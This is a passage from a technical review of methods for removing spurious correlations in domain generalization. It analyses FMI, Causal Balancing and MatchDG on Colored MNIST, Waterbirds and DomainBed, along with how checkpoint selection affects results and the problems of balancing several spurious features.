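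Li and Xie attribute the weak results to training data without a strong spurious signal, which violates their assumptions. They add that subsampling loses some examples and that more training steps should solve the problem. But a shortage of examples would normally pull a network's accuracy towards chance, which is 50%. This network scored 27%, so it must have learned something that is systematically wrong in the test environment.

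The proportions in the training data suggest what it learned. DomainBed draws equally from the two training environments, so one can average their rates:

| Test environment | Training environments | Colour matches label in training | Shape matches label in training | Best clue after matching | Test accuracy of that clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 45% | 75% | reversed colour | 10% |
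| 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 50% | 75% | none | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 85% | 75% | shape | 75% |

Colour is a better clue than shape only in the last row. In the other two rows, ERM should learn shape, so matching removes shape as a clue and leaves colour as it was. In the first row, colour still matches the label 45% of the time, so predicting the opposite label from colour is right 55% of the time. A second network that learned this reversed rule perfectly would score 10% in an environment where colour matches the label 90% of the time. The clue is weak, so the network probably learned it only in part, which would explain a score between 10% and 50%. In the second row, nothing in the images predicts the label after matching, and FMI's 47.5% is close to guessing.

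This explanation is inferred from the numbers, since Li and Xie do not report what the first network learned in each case. Two other results support it. When Li and Xie selected models by a different criterion, ERM reached 71.6% on environment 0.1 and 72.9% on environment 0.2, about the same as a network that sees only grey digits, so ERM did learn shape from these training sets. Just Train Twice, which also gives extra weight to a first network's errors, fell below 50% in the same two environments.

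If the explanation is right, more training steps would make the second network learn the reversed colour rule more thoroughly, and its accuracy on environment 0.1 would fall towards 10%.

### How the choice of checkpoint changes the results

Training produces many candidate networks, one for each setting of the options and each checkpoint at which someone could stop. Normally the practitioner picks the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. This is harder when the test environment differs from the training environments, because a network that relies on colour will also score well on validation images in which colour goes with the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three ways of choosing:

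- Training-domain selection uses held-out images from the training environments.
- Leave-one-domain-out selection trains on all but one of the training environments, measures accuracy on the remaining one, and repeats this for each of them. It chooses the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training environments.
- Test-domain selection uses held-out images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

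Li and Xie chose leave-one-domain-out selection for their main results and gave the other two in an appendix:

| Selection | Method | Test on 0.1 | Test on 0.2 | Test on 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 49.9% | 53.3% | 10.0% | 37.7% |
| leave-one-domain-out | FMI | 27.0% | 47.5% | 57.9% | 44.1% |
| training-domain | ERM | 71.6% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 51.6% |
| training-domain | FMI | 22.3% | 51.3% | 28.0% | 33.8% |
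| test-domain | ERM | 63.4% | 67.9% | 24.1% | 51.8% |
| test-domain | FMI | 22.4% | 50.8% | 60.9% | 44.7% |

FMI has a higher average than ERM only with leave-one-domain-out selection. That criterion particularly disadvantages ERM in the first two columns. When the test environment is 0.1, for example, the procedure trains one network on environment 0.2 and measures it on 0.9, then does the reverse. Both networks learn to use colour and do badly, because colour indicates the opposite label in the other environment. A barely trained network that guesses scores 50% and looks better. The procedure therefore probably picked checkpoints at which ERM had hardly learned anything, which would explain its scores of around 50%.

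FMI's accuracy is similar under all three criteria in the first column (22% to 27%) and the second (48% to 51%). In the third column, it ranges from 28.0% to 60.9%.

The difference is even larger with a single training environment, the case for which Li and Xie designed the method. Leave-one-domain-out selection is then impossible. They trained on environment 0.1 and tested on 0.9, then repeated the experiment with rates of 0.05 and 0.95:

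| Method | 0.1 to 0.9, training-domain | 0.1 to 0.9, test-domain | 0.05 to 0.95, training-domain | 0.05 to 0.95, test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.1% | 12.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| IB-IRM | 10.0% | 42.0% | 5.0% | 45.6% |
| FMI | 30.7% | 71.1% | 21.4% | 69.1% |

IB-IRM, a variant of IRM that also limits how much information the features carry, was the best competing method when models were selected on the test domain. FMI's 71.1% is close to the maximum of 75%, so the second network must have relied almost entirely on shape. The 30.7% result shows that selecting a model by its accuracy on the training environment may not yield that network. A colour detector scores 90% on validation images from environment 0.1, while a perfect shape detector scores only 75%, so this criterion favours checkpoints where the second network still uses colour.

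The 71.1% figure may depend less on test data than the name "test-domain selection" suggests. In DomainBed, this criterion considers only the final checkpoint, and Li and Xie say that they used default settings. If so, there was nothing to select, and 71.1% is the accuracy at the end of training. ERM's results fit this reading. On environment 0.1, ERM scored 63.4% with test-domain selection and 71.6% with training-domain selection, which could not happen if test-domain selection had picked the best checkpoint for the test environment. If this reading is right, a practitioner could get the same result without test data by deciding in advance to keep the last checkpoint, but would still need a way to choose the number of training steps.

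Default settings also affect the comparison with other methods. In Li and Xie's experiments, IRM reached 49.8% on environment 0.9 with test-domain selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz searched over 20 random settings and got 65.2% with IRM, more than FMI's 60.9%. Nobody has reported how much FMI would gain from a similar search.

FMI did worse with two training environments than with one (60.9% against 71.1% under test-domain selection), although the second environment contains more digits whose colour disagrees with their label. This is possibly because colour is right for 85% of the pooled images instead of 90%, which makes it only slightly better than shape. The first network may then also use some shape, which weakens the matching.

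### Balancing the validation data too

A practitioner can also balance the validation data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, did this with a spurious feature that they inferred from differences between environments. They paired each validation image with the image that was most similar in that feature but had a different label. Colour predicts the label poorly in these pairs, so a model that detects colour no longer gets an unusually high validation score.

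The table gives the accuracy on environment 0.9 of Colored MNIST, without any use of test images for selection:

| Method | Ordinary data | Balanced validation data | Balanced training and validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 30.7% | 69.7% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 40.1% | 67.6% |
| VREx | 10.2% | 49.9% | 68.3% |

VREx penalises differences in risk between environments. Balancing only the validation data did not change how these networks were trained, so the entire gain in the middle column comes from choosing better among them. With both kinds of balancing, ERM also scored 71.4% on environment 0.1 and 72.4% on environment 0.2. Unlike FMI, the method therefore did not harm the network in the two cases where ERM already learns shape.

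FMI could balance its validation data in the same way, using the first network's predicted label. At a rate of 0.1, this would reduce a colour detector's validation accuracy from 90% to 50% and leave a shape detector's at 75%. But it would work only if the first network had learned colour. If it had learned shape, the balanced validation set would favour colour, and selection would repeat the mistake made in training.

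Any validation set that avoids the problem contains some extra information. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that selecting by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection, at least for methods presented as not needing group labels. By that standard, such a method must also choose its checkpoint without group labels.

### Training both networks together

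Li and Xie conclude that training both networks together generally works better than training the first one beforehand. This is true for environment 0.9:

| Training of the first network | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| together with the second | 28.0% | 57.9% | 60.9% |
| 4,000 steps beforehand | 10.4% | 17.1% | 15.6% |
| 5,000 steps beforehand | 10.1% | 22.5% | 11.6% |

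The likely cause is that the first network memorises many of the exceptions when it trains for long beforehand.

Averaged over all three environments, however, 5,000 steps of prior training gave 46.0% with training-domain selection, compared with 33.8% for joint training. Prior training was also ahead with test-domain selection, by 45.8% to 44.7%, but joint training was ahead with leave-one-domain-out selection, by 44.1% to 38.2%. The 46.0% is the average of 58.6%, 69.3% and 10.1%, which resemble ERM's scores of 71.6%, 72.9% and 10.3%. Matching after long prior training therefore seems to have changed little. That could happen if the program trains on an unbalanced batch whenever it finds no errors to match, but Li and Xie do not describe what it does in that case.

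They also used Grad-CAM to highlight the parts of an image that influenced each network's answer. The network trained with FMI responded to distinctive parts of the digits, such as the loops in 6 and 8, while the ERM network responded to areas unrelated to shape. These few pictures are weak evidence that FMI can learn shape, because the colour is in the same pixels as the shape. The 71.1% accuracy on reversed colours is much stronger evidence.

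### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds experiment is harder to interpret because Li and Xie describe it inconsistently. They divided the photographs into four environments, one for each combination of bird and background. According to the main text, they tested on landbirds with a water background. But the results table's caption gives land backgrounds as the test environment, and an appendix caption gives water backgrounds as the training environment.

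The two captions agree, but a network trained only on water backgrounds cannot use the background to tell the birds apart, so FMI would have no spurious background to balance. The classes would still be very uneven, with mostly waterbirds in training and mostly landbirds in the test. FMI gives both classes equal weight within each predicted group, which could help with this shift in class proportions even if it had no effect on the use of backgrounds.

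If the main text is right, the training data contain no landbirds on water and so violate overlap. Under either reading, the experiment is not a clean test of balancing.

The networks had the ResNet-18 architecture, and Li and Xie chose checkpoints by training-domain selection. Over five runs, the accuracies were:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| CausIRL (CORAL) | 68.6 ± 1.0% |
| FMI | 64.8 ± 8.0% |
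| MMD | 62.2 ± 2.8% |
| CORAL | 55.0 ± 3.5% |
| ERM | 54.8 ± 4.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 50.5 ± 1.6% |

The text states that FMI "consistently outperforms other methods", but CausIRL, which penalises differences between the features of two random groups, had a higher average and varied much less. Li and Xie describe the ± figures as standard deviations. On that basis, the 3.8-point gap between CausIRL and FMI is about as large as its standard error, so five runs are too few to rank the two. FMI's 10-point lead over ERM is about 2.4 standard errors and is probably real. These figures can't be compared with the worst-group accuracies that other papers report for Waterbirds, because the split is different.

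Li and Xie have published their code, so others could determine which split they used. No independent replication or follow-up of FMI seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### A test for whether the first network is spurious

Li and Xie propose a test, run before FMI, of whether the first network has learned the spurious feature. The test requires labelled images from a second environment as well as the training data. If the relation between the network's prediction and the label changes between the two environments, they take this as evidence that the learned feature is spurious.

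The test has four steps:

1. Train the first network by ERM.
2. Take 200 images from each environment for which the network predicts label 1, and count how many really have label 1.
3. Compare the counts with a chi-square test.
4. Do the same for images with predicted label 0.

The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed counts $O$ and the counts $E$ that one would expect if the proportions were equal, each divided by $E$:

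$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}.$$

With two labels, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Li and Xie advise using FMI if the result is significant and keeping the ERM network otherwise.

The next table works through several cases with the counts that one would see on average. In the X-ray case, the network recognises real signs of disease and is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy patients:

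| What the network follows | Training data | Second environment | Label 1 in training | Label 1 in second | $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | rate 0.1 | rate 0.9 | 180 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 256 |
| shape | rate 0.1 | rate 0.9 | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 0 |
| reversed colour | rate 0.8 | rate 0.7 | 160 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 5.3 |
| signs of disease | 50% sick | 10% sick | 180 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 76 |
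| nothing (guesses) | rate 0.1 | rate 0.9 | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0 |

The first two rows correspond to Li and Xie's main demonstration. In environment 0.9, the p-value was close to zero for the ERM network trained on environment 0.1, but stayed above 0.05 for the network trained with FMI. Passing the test doesn't by itself show that a network has learned shape. A network that guesses would also pass (last row), so the result needs to be read together with the network's accuracy.

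The procedure would have prevented FMI's worst result, a score of 27.0% after training on a mixture of environments 0.2 and 0.9. Li and Xie applied the procedure to a network trained on the same mixture and concluded that ERM had already learned a good feature, so FMI was unnecessary. Using ERM for the first two test environments and FMI for the third would have averaged 57.5% with training-domain selection, compared with 51.6% for ERM alone and 33.8% for FMI alone.

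### When the test gives the wrong answer

The test requires a second environment, although Li and Xie present FMI as a method that does not need several. Some outside information is necessary because the training data alone are not enough to determine which feature is reliable. But the same 200 labelled images per predicted label could be used for a more direct check: training both networks and comparing their accuracy on the new images. With 200 images, the standard error of each accuracy is at most 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 10% from 58%.

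If the second environment resembles the first, the test has little power to detect a spurious feature. Li and Xie give two examples in which the test did not reject the ERM network, and both times they conclude that the network is good enough. In the first example, they trained at a rate of 0.6 and tested at 0.4. Reversed colour predicts the label correctly for 60% of the training images and shape does for 75%, so ERM should learn shape, and the conclusion is reasonable.

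In the second example, they trained at 0.8 and tested at 0.7. Reversed colour is now right for 80% of the training images, more than shape, so ERM should mostly learn colour. Colour's accuracy falls by only ten points in the second environment. Even for a network that follows colour alone, comparing 200 images from each environment would detect a drop of this size only about 64% of the time. Raising this to 90% would take about 400 images from each. A network that also uses shape would change less, so its drop would be harder to detect. Keeping the ERM network here could be a serious mistake, since reversed colour is right for only 10% of the images at a rate of 0.1. A non-significant result may just mean that the two environments are too similar.

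The test can also reject a network that has learned the true feature. In the X-ray row of the table, the signs of disease are the same at both hospitals, and the network recognises them equally well. But when only 10% of the patients are sick, the proportion of positive predictions that are correct falls from 90% to 50%, so the test rejects the network. A practitioner who followed the advice would then balance the label against a good predictor and remove the signal it relies on.

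This happens in graph C, where the label causes the true feature. In graphs A and B with constant label noise, a perfect shape detector would not have this problem, because a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with the same probability no matter how common such digits are. But a real network makes mistakes on illegible digits, so its predictions become less reliable where those digits are more common.

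*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) explains that interventions often change how common different inputs are, which can look like a change in the relation between feature and label unless a test compares exactly like with like. Li and Xie's test compares images that share only a predicted label, so the mix of inputs can still differ a lot. The 2026 paper instead groups examples by the features themselves and shuffles the environment labels within each group to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Even this more careful test wrongly rejected truly stable features in 6.0% to 8.7% of cases.

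## Inferring the spurious variable from several environments

FMI infers the spurious feature only from one classifier's mistakes, whereas Causal Balancing, a method by Wang and colleagues, looks for it in the images. The method fits a generative model of the images to data from several environments, infers a hidden variable whose relation to the label varies between environments, and matches examples on that variable. Practitioners don't have to record colours or backgrounds, but they must know which environment each image came from.

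### How Causal Balancing works

The method assumes that the label and a hidden variable $Z$ together produce the image:

$$X = f(Y, Z) + \text{noise}.$$

The function $f$ is the same in every environment, while the association between $Y$ and $Z$ can change. The label and the true feature are a single variable in this model, so the model does not cover mislabelled images.

To recover $Z$, Wang and colleagues train a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a few uncertain numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Here the decoder also receives the label, so $Z$ does not have to contain it. Training maximises

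$$\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(X \mid Y,Z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q^e(Z \mid X,Y)\,\|\,p^e(Z \mid Y)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's output $q^e$ close to a bell-shaped distribution $p^e(Z \mid Y)$, which the model learns separately for each label and environment. All environments share one decoder.

Bayes' rule then turns these distributions into the probability of each label given $Z$, which is a balancing score. Suppose the labels are equally common and $Z$ is a single shade with variance 1 within each label and a mean of 1 for label 1 and −1 for label 0. The probability of label 1 is $1/(1+e^{-2z})$, or 0.88 at shade 1 and 0.5 at shade 0.

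To build the training batches, the method draws examples at random from every environment. It matches each example, as described earlier, with partners from the same environment that have different labels and the closest scores. It picks the partners' labels at random.

The procedure changes only the batches, so it works with any training method. The compute needed to search for matches grows with the square of the dataset's size, but the search can run before training.

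Adding partners improves the balance but worsens the matches. On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, accuracy rose with the number of partners at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. Wang and colleagues chose four partners for that dataset, although full balance requires nine. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, they used two. Even with exact matches, two partners would lower a label's probability only from 90% to 30%, whereas full balance would lower it to 1.5%.

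### How many environments the model needs

Wang and colleagues' identifiability theorem states when the data determine $Z$ up to a simple transformation. Let $m$ be the number of classes, $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of training environments, $n$ the number of dimensions of $Z$, and $k$ the number of statistics that describe each dimension (two if both its mean and its variance can change). The theorem requires

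$$m\,|\mathcal{E}| > n\,k,$$

and the distributions of $Z$ must differ in enough independent ways between the combinations of label and environment. Colored MNIST has two classes and two training environments. With $k = 1$, the count allows at most three dimensions.

As stated, the theorem is false, because the decoder can treat each label differently. In the shade example, a new variable can measure each digit's shade relative to the average for its label. A decoder that adds the average back produces the same images, so both models fit the data equally well. But because the new variable is unrelated to the label, every digit gets a score of 0.5, and matching on that score leaves the shades unbalanced. More environments do not remove the ambiguity, since the decoder can apply the same shift in all of them. The error in the proof is that it compares one noise-free image under two labels,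 although under the model's assumptions each such image has only one.

In practice, the decoder can still learn a common code for all labels. When Wang and colleagues took $Z$ from one coloured digit and decoded it with a different label, the colour and some of the style stayed the same while the shape changed. This is probably because drawing red the same way for every label is easier for a network to learn.

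*Should Bias be Eliminated?* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a later model whose decoder does not receive the label. The identifiability result it uses holds the label fixed and requires $n+1$ environments for a spurious variable with $n$ dimensions, regardless of the number of classes. VLCS, a collection of photographs in five classes, has three training environments, which would then support two dimensions. Wang and colleagues used seven dimensions for it.

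How much the environments differ also matters. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model with Gaussian data in which the label affects the spurious features more strongly in some environments than in others. Its sufficient condition requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. If the effect is equally strong in every environment, no amount of data identifies the true features. If the strengths differ only slightly, the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

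Zhou and colleagues suggest checking how far each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. In Colored MNIST, the colour's correlation with the label is 0.8 at a colour-flip rate of 0.1 and 0.6 at a rate of 0.2, a range of 0.2. Adding environments between those rates would not widen the range, but adding one at a rate of 0.9, where the correlation is −0.8, would widen it to 1.6.

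Even when the data contain enough information to identify the true features, there may be no practical way to find them. On synthetic data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as an exhaustive search to find the true features equally well. Zhou and colleagues also prove that some identifiable cases have no efficient solution if a related search problem is hard.

### The worst-case guarantee

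Wang and colleagues' other main theorem, on the classifier, covers all environments with the same $P(X \mid Y,Z)$, whatever the association between $Y$ and $Z$. It states that, among the best predictors for each of these environments, the one for the balanced distribution has the lowest worst-case log loss.

The bound given earlier guarantees that the balanced predictor never does worse than random guessing. The theorem assumes the environments are diverse enough that every predictor fitted to an unbalanced one does worse than random guessing in at least one other environment.

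This assumption fails when the association is weak. For Colored MNIST at a rate of 0.45, the best predicted probabilities depend slightly on colour. Their log loss never exceeds 0.64, even where colour always contradicts the label, while guessing gives 0.69. The theorem's set of environments includes such weak associations. The theorem's conclusion still holds for Colored MNIST, but for a different reason. The shape-based predictor has a log loss of 0.56 in every environment, and no predictor can do better when colour is random.

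The theorem does not cover label noise in graph A, where balancing causes a distortion. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, use weights that would avoid this distortion. They divide each example's loss by the probability of its true feature given its spurious feature, so the weight does not depend on the label. This makes the two features independent and preserves the probability of the label given the true feature. The weights are hard to estimate when neither feature is recorded. Qin and colleagues estimate them with a Fourier transform and clustering, and they warn that adjusting for the wrong variable can introduce bias.

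### Results on coloured digits

In the ten-class version of Colored MNIST, each digit is its own class, a quarter of the labels are wrong, and each label has its own colour. Colour disagrees with the label in 10% and 20% of examples in the training environments and 90% in the test environment. The paper's description swaps agreement and disagreement, but only this reading fits its results. The table gives test accuracies with model selection on the training domains. CORAL makes the mean and covariance of a network's features similar across environments.

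| Training method | Ten classes, random batches | Ten classes, matched batches | Two classes, random batches | Two classes, matched batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.25% | 69.8% | 10.0% | 37.6% |
| IRM | 13.13% | 63.8% | 10.2% | 31.1% |
| Group DRO | 21.06% | 69.3% | 10.0% | 17.0% |
| CORAL | 13.1% | 70.1% | 9.9% | 57.2% |

A classifier that ignores colour can reach 75% at most, so matching nearly solves the ten-class task. A method by Bao and colleagues reached 69.7% without a generative model, using a classifier's right and wrong predictions instead.

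The two-class result is much weaker, and for ERM it is below the 50% expected from guessing, but the tests differ in difficulty. With ten colours, a disagreement rate of 0.9 means that a digit has its label's colour 10% of the time. If the other nine colours are equally likely, this is chance, and the test is equivalent to a perfect intervention on colour. The two-class test reverses the association between colour and label, so a model that still uses colour loses more accuracy.

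Another likely reason is that $Z$ contains some information about shape. Each of the two classes covers five digits, so the label alone does not determine which digit the decoder should draw. With noisy labels, it does not even determine which group of five the digit belongs to. If $Z$ supplies that information, matching on $Z$ makes shape less useful for predicting the label. ERM with matched batches reached only 38.4% even with test-domain selection, so poor model selection does not explain the result.

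With training-domain selection, FMI scored 28.0% on the same test. The methods differ more where ERM already learns shape. Matched batches left ERM's accuracy almost unchanged on environment 0.1 (71.5%, from 71.7%) and lowered it slightly on environment 0.2 (71.2%, from 72.9%), while FMI did much worse than ERM on both. Causal Balancing does not match on a classifier's output, so it does not balance away the true feature when a classifier has learned it.

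### Results on DomainBed

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on all seven DomainBed datasets, using each environment in turn for testing:

| Dataset | Classes | Dimensions of $Z$ | ERM | ERM with matched batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 2 | 3 | 51.5% | 60.1% |
| Rotated MNIST | 10 | 16 | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| VLCS | 5 | 7 | 77.5% | 76.1% |
| PACS | 7 | 10 | 85.5% | 86.1% |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 64 | 66.5% | 67.1% |
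| TerraIncognita | 10 | 14 | 46.1% | 48.0% |
| DomainNet | 345 | 64 | 40.9% | 42.6% |
| Average | | | 66.6% | 68.2% |

Colored MNIST accounts for about three quarters of the average gain. Without it, the average rises by half a point, from 69.1% to 69.6%. Colored MNIST also accounts for nearly all of the gain in the paper's best result, where matching raised CORAL's average from 67.5% to 69.7%, ahead of all 20 methods in the comparison. On the six other datasets, CORAL averaged 70.1% without matching and 70.2% with it.

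Wang and colleagues attribute the large gain on Colored MNIST to colour being easy for a small VAE to learn. On Rotated MNIST, every digit in an environment has the same rotation, so rotation is already balanced and matching only adds noise. On VLCS, matching lowered accuracy with all four training methods. Wang and colleagues argue that the dataset's five classes allow too few dimensions to capture its varied, realistic photographs.

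They also credit the gains on OfficeHome and DomainNet to the large number of classes, which allows a larger $Z$. The evidence is mixed, since ERM gained 1.7 points on DomainNet but only 0.6 on OfficeHome, less than the 1.9 points it gained on TerraIncognita, which has ten classes.

### Matching on the true feature instead

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) introduces MatchDG, which pairs images from different environments that share the true feature, such as two photographs of the same person from different angles. This is the opposite of Causal Balancing, which pairs images that have different labels but the same spurious feature. MatchDG then trains a classifier with a penalty on the distance between the internal representations of the paired images, which discourages the classifier from using anything that differs within a pair.

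A simpler approach would require only that the representations of each class have the same distribution in every environment. Mahajan and colleagues give an example where this fails. The label is 1 if a true feature $t$ is positive, and the inputs are $t + s$ and $s$, where $s$ is 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other. The values of $t$ also differ between the environments, so that $t + s$ always lies between 2 and 4 for label 1 and between −1 and 1 for label 0. A threshold of 1.5 on $t + s$ classifies every training example correctly and satisfies the requirement. In a test environment with $s = 0$, its accuracy is only 62.5%. Subtracting the second input from the first recovers $t$ and gives 100% accuracy.

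The true matches are usually unknown, so MatchDG estimates them. It assumes that images of the same class are more alike in their true features than images of different classes. It starts with random pairs of images of the same class from different environments and trains a network to give the two images in each pair similar representations, and images of other classes different ones. At regular intervals, it replaces each image's partner with the image of the same class from another environment that is most similar in the network's representation. It then trains the classifier with the resulting pairs.

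On MNIST digits rotated by 30 and 45 degrees in training and by 0 and 90 degrees at test time, ERM reached 59.7% accuracy, MatchDG 69.7%, and a version given the true matches 80.4%. In the main experiment, which used more training angles, about 29% of MatchDG's pairs were true matches, so better matching could still improve the results.

MatchDG did less well on chest X-rays with a planted spurious feature. Mahajan and colleagues shifted all the healthy patients' training images downwards, but not the test images. Accuracy rose from 55.1% to 58.2% when one hospital dataset was the test set, but fell from 60.9% to 59.0% and from 53.4% to 53.2% with the other two. They suspect that variability among the training images explains the mixed results. A simpler explanation is that two healthy training images always share the planted shift, so the penalty never discourages a network from using it.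 Colored MNIST would pose a milder form of this problem, because two digits with the same label, drawn at random from different training environments, have the same colour 74% of the time.

### What each method requires

| Method | Training data | Main assumption | Examples it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMI | one environment | an ordinary classifier follows only the spurious feature | different labels, same predicted label |
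| Causal Balancing | several known environments | the VAE recovers the spurious feature and leaves out the true one | different labels, closest scores |
| MatchDG | at least two known environments | images of one class are more alike in the true feature than images of different classes | same label, different environments |

FMI needs the least data, even including the few hundred labelled images from a second environment that its test requires. Causal Balancing and MatchDG need a full training set from each environment. Someone with large training sets from two environments can use any of the three.

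## Several spurious features, and features that carry part of the true signal

The examples so far had one spurious feature, separate from the true one. Photographs and texts usually contain several spurious features, and a single feature can depend on both the label and something irrelevant. In language, a word that models rely on too much may also be part of what determines the label. Balancing can fail in any of these cases, even when the recorded feature is perfectly balanced.

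### A second marker

Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross to their MNIST task, in which coloured noise at the top of the image is a strong clue to whether the digit is small or large. The cross appeared on one side for 80% of the small digits and on the other side for 90% of the large ones. They then balanced the label against the colour but not against the cross.

The resulting networks were 76.9% accurate on the balanced data but 64.7% accurate on data where neither marker was related to the label. They scored 55.5% on the worst combination of label and colour. The same procedure without the cross had given 88.0% and 83.6%. The networks relied on the cross, which still helped predict the label after the colour was balanced.

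Correcting one feature can even lower accuracy on some groups. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a model in which the features are independent of one another given the label. With unlimited data, the best classifier adds up the evidence from all the features. A feature that matches the label with probability $\rho$ contributes $s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, with a plus sign if it matches the label of the example at hand and a minus sign if it conflicts. When the true feature matches the label, the classifier is right if

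$$s_T + \sum_{\text{matching}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflicting}} s_j > 0.$$

Alavi removes a spurious feature by editing the training images so that a coin toss determines its value. The feature then drops out of the sum. Balancing on the feature has the same effect in this model.

Suppose the coloured digits also have a border, and that colour and border each match the label 90% of the time. Shape contributes 1.10, and colour and border contribute 2.20 each. The totals for digits with the right shape are:

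| Digits | Nothing balanced | Border balanced | Both balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour and border match | 5.49 | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| only the colour conflicts | 1.10 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| only the border conflicts | 1.10 | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| both conflict | −3.30 | −1.10 | 1.10 |

The classifier gets the second row right before the border is balanced and wrong afterwards. It gives colour the same weight as before, but the border no longer counteracts it. Balancing more features never reduces the lowest total in each column, which is how Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy cannot get worse in this model.

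### Evidence from images

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, compare this problem to the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built the UrbanCars dataset to measure it. Each image shows a car against an urban or rural background, with an object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car 95% of the time.

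Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect performance on images where both clues conflict with the car. Li and colleagues therefore also measure how far accuracy drops when only the background conflicts and when only the object does. They report that many existing remedies reduce one gap and widen the other. In Alavi's tests on the same dataset, Just Train Twice closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

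Li and colleagues also found a spurious feature that was already in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When the researchers put a similar watermark on all the validation images, a standard network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. A network trained on images with altered textures, to reduce its reliance on texture, gained 52 points on cartons. But its overall accuracy fell by only 17.3 points, so by that measure it depended less on the watermark than the standard network did. This makes the comparison weaker evidence for the effect than the UrbanCars results.

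Alavi's own experiments test the theory more directly. In one, networks learned to tell cats from dogs in images with four added markers, such as a coloured border, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on similar images and 0% on the worst group. Randomising all four markers raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animal alone. Randomising only some of them could lower accuracy, which fell by an average of 32.7 points when a marker that had matched the label was randomised while another still conflicted with the label.

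The effect was smaller in bird photographs with two spurious features, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds whose watermark conflicted with the label. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds whose background conflicted with the label. Worst-group accuracy still rose, from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised and 98.2% with both. These networks had already learned about birds from pretraining on ImageNet, so they had a strong true feature to use instead of the spurious ones.

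Real networks need not follow such a simple sum. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one, and leaves the interaction for further study. Shortcut reliance is also hard to measure, because tests usually confirm only that a model avoids the shortcuts people already know about (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). Schrouff and colleagues could detect reliance on the cross because the cross and the label were not associated in their test data, whereas test data balanced on colour alone would have hidden most of the problem.

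### Why joint balancing runs out of data

Several known spurious features can be balanced together, but this can discard most of the data. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, UrbanCars has 4,000 training images of each of its two kinds of car. Of the city cars, about 3,610 have both an urban background and an urban object, 190 have only the background, 190 have only the object, and 10 have neither. Cutting every combination of car, background and object to 10 images leaves 80 of the 8,000.

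Each additional feature doubles the number of cells and makes the rarest ones 20 times smaller. The table shows the average numbers for 8,000 images and features that match the label 95% of the time, independently of one another given the label:

| Features | Cells | Images in each rarest cell | Kept with equal cells | Kept by matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 800 |
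| 3 | 16 | 0.5 | 8 | 116 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.001 | 0 | 19 |

Matching equalises the two kinds of car within each combination of features but does not make the combinations equally common, so it discards much less. With two features, it keeps all the images in which background and object indicate different kinds of car, because these already contain as many city cars as country cars. These images make up 95% of the matched set but only 9.5% of the original data. With more features, even matching leaves very little data.

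Reweighting cannot make up for an empty cell either, because there are no examples to weight. In Alavi's experiment with four markers, the rarest combinations averaged 0.025 images per class. Methods that use group labels had few or no examples of these combinations, and worst-group accuracy was 0.2% for Just Train Twice, 34.4% for Group DRO and 43.6% for balanced last-layer retraining. CelebA records 39 attributes besides hair colour. Together with hair colour, they have more than a trillion possible combinations, while the dataset has about 200,000 photographs.

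A less demanding goal is to make the label uncorrelated with each feature separately. One looks for non-negative weights, as even as possible, that satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \bar y)(z_{ij} - \bar z_j) = 0 \quad\text{for every feature } j,$$

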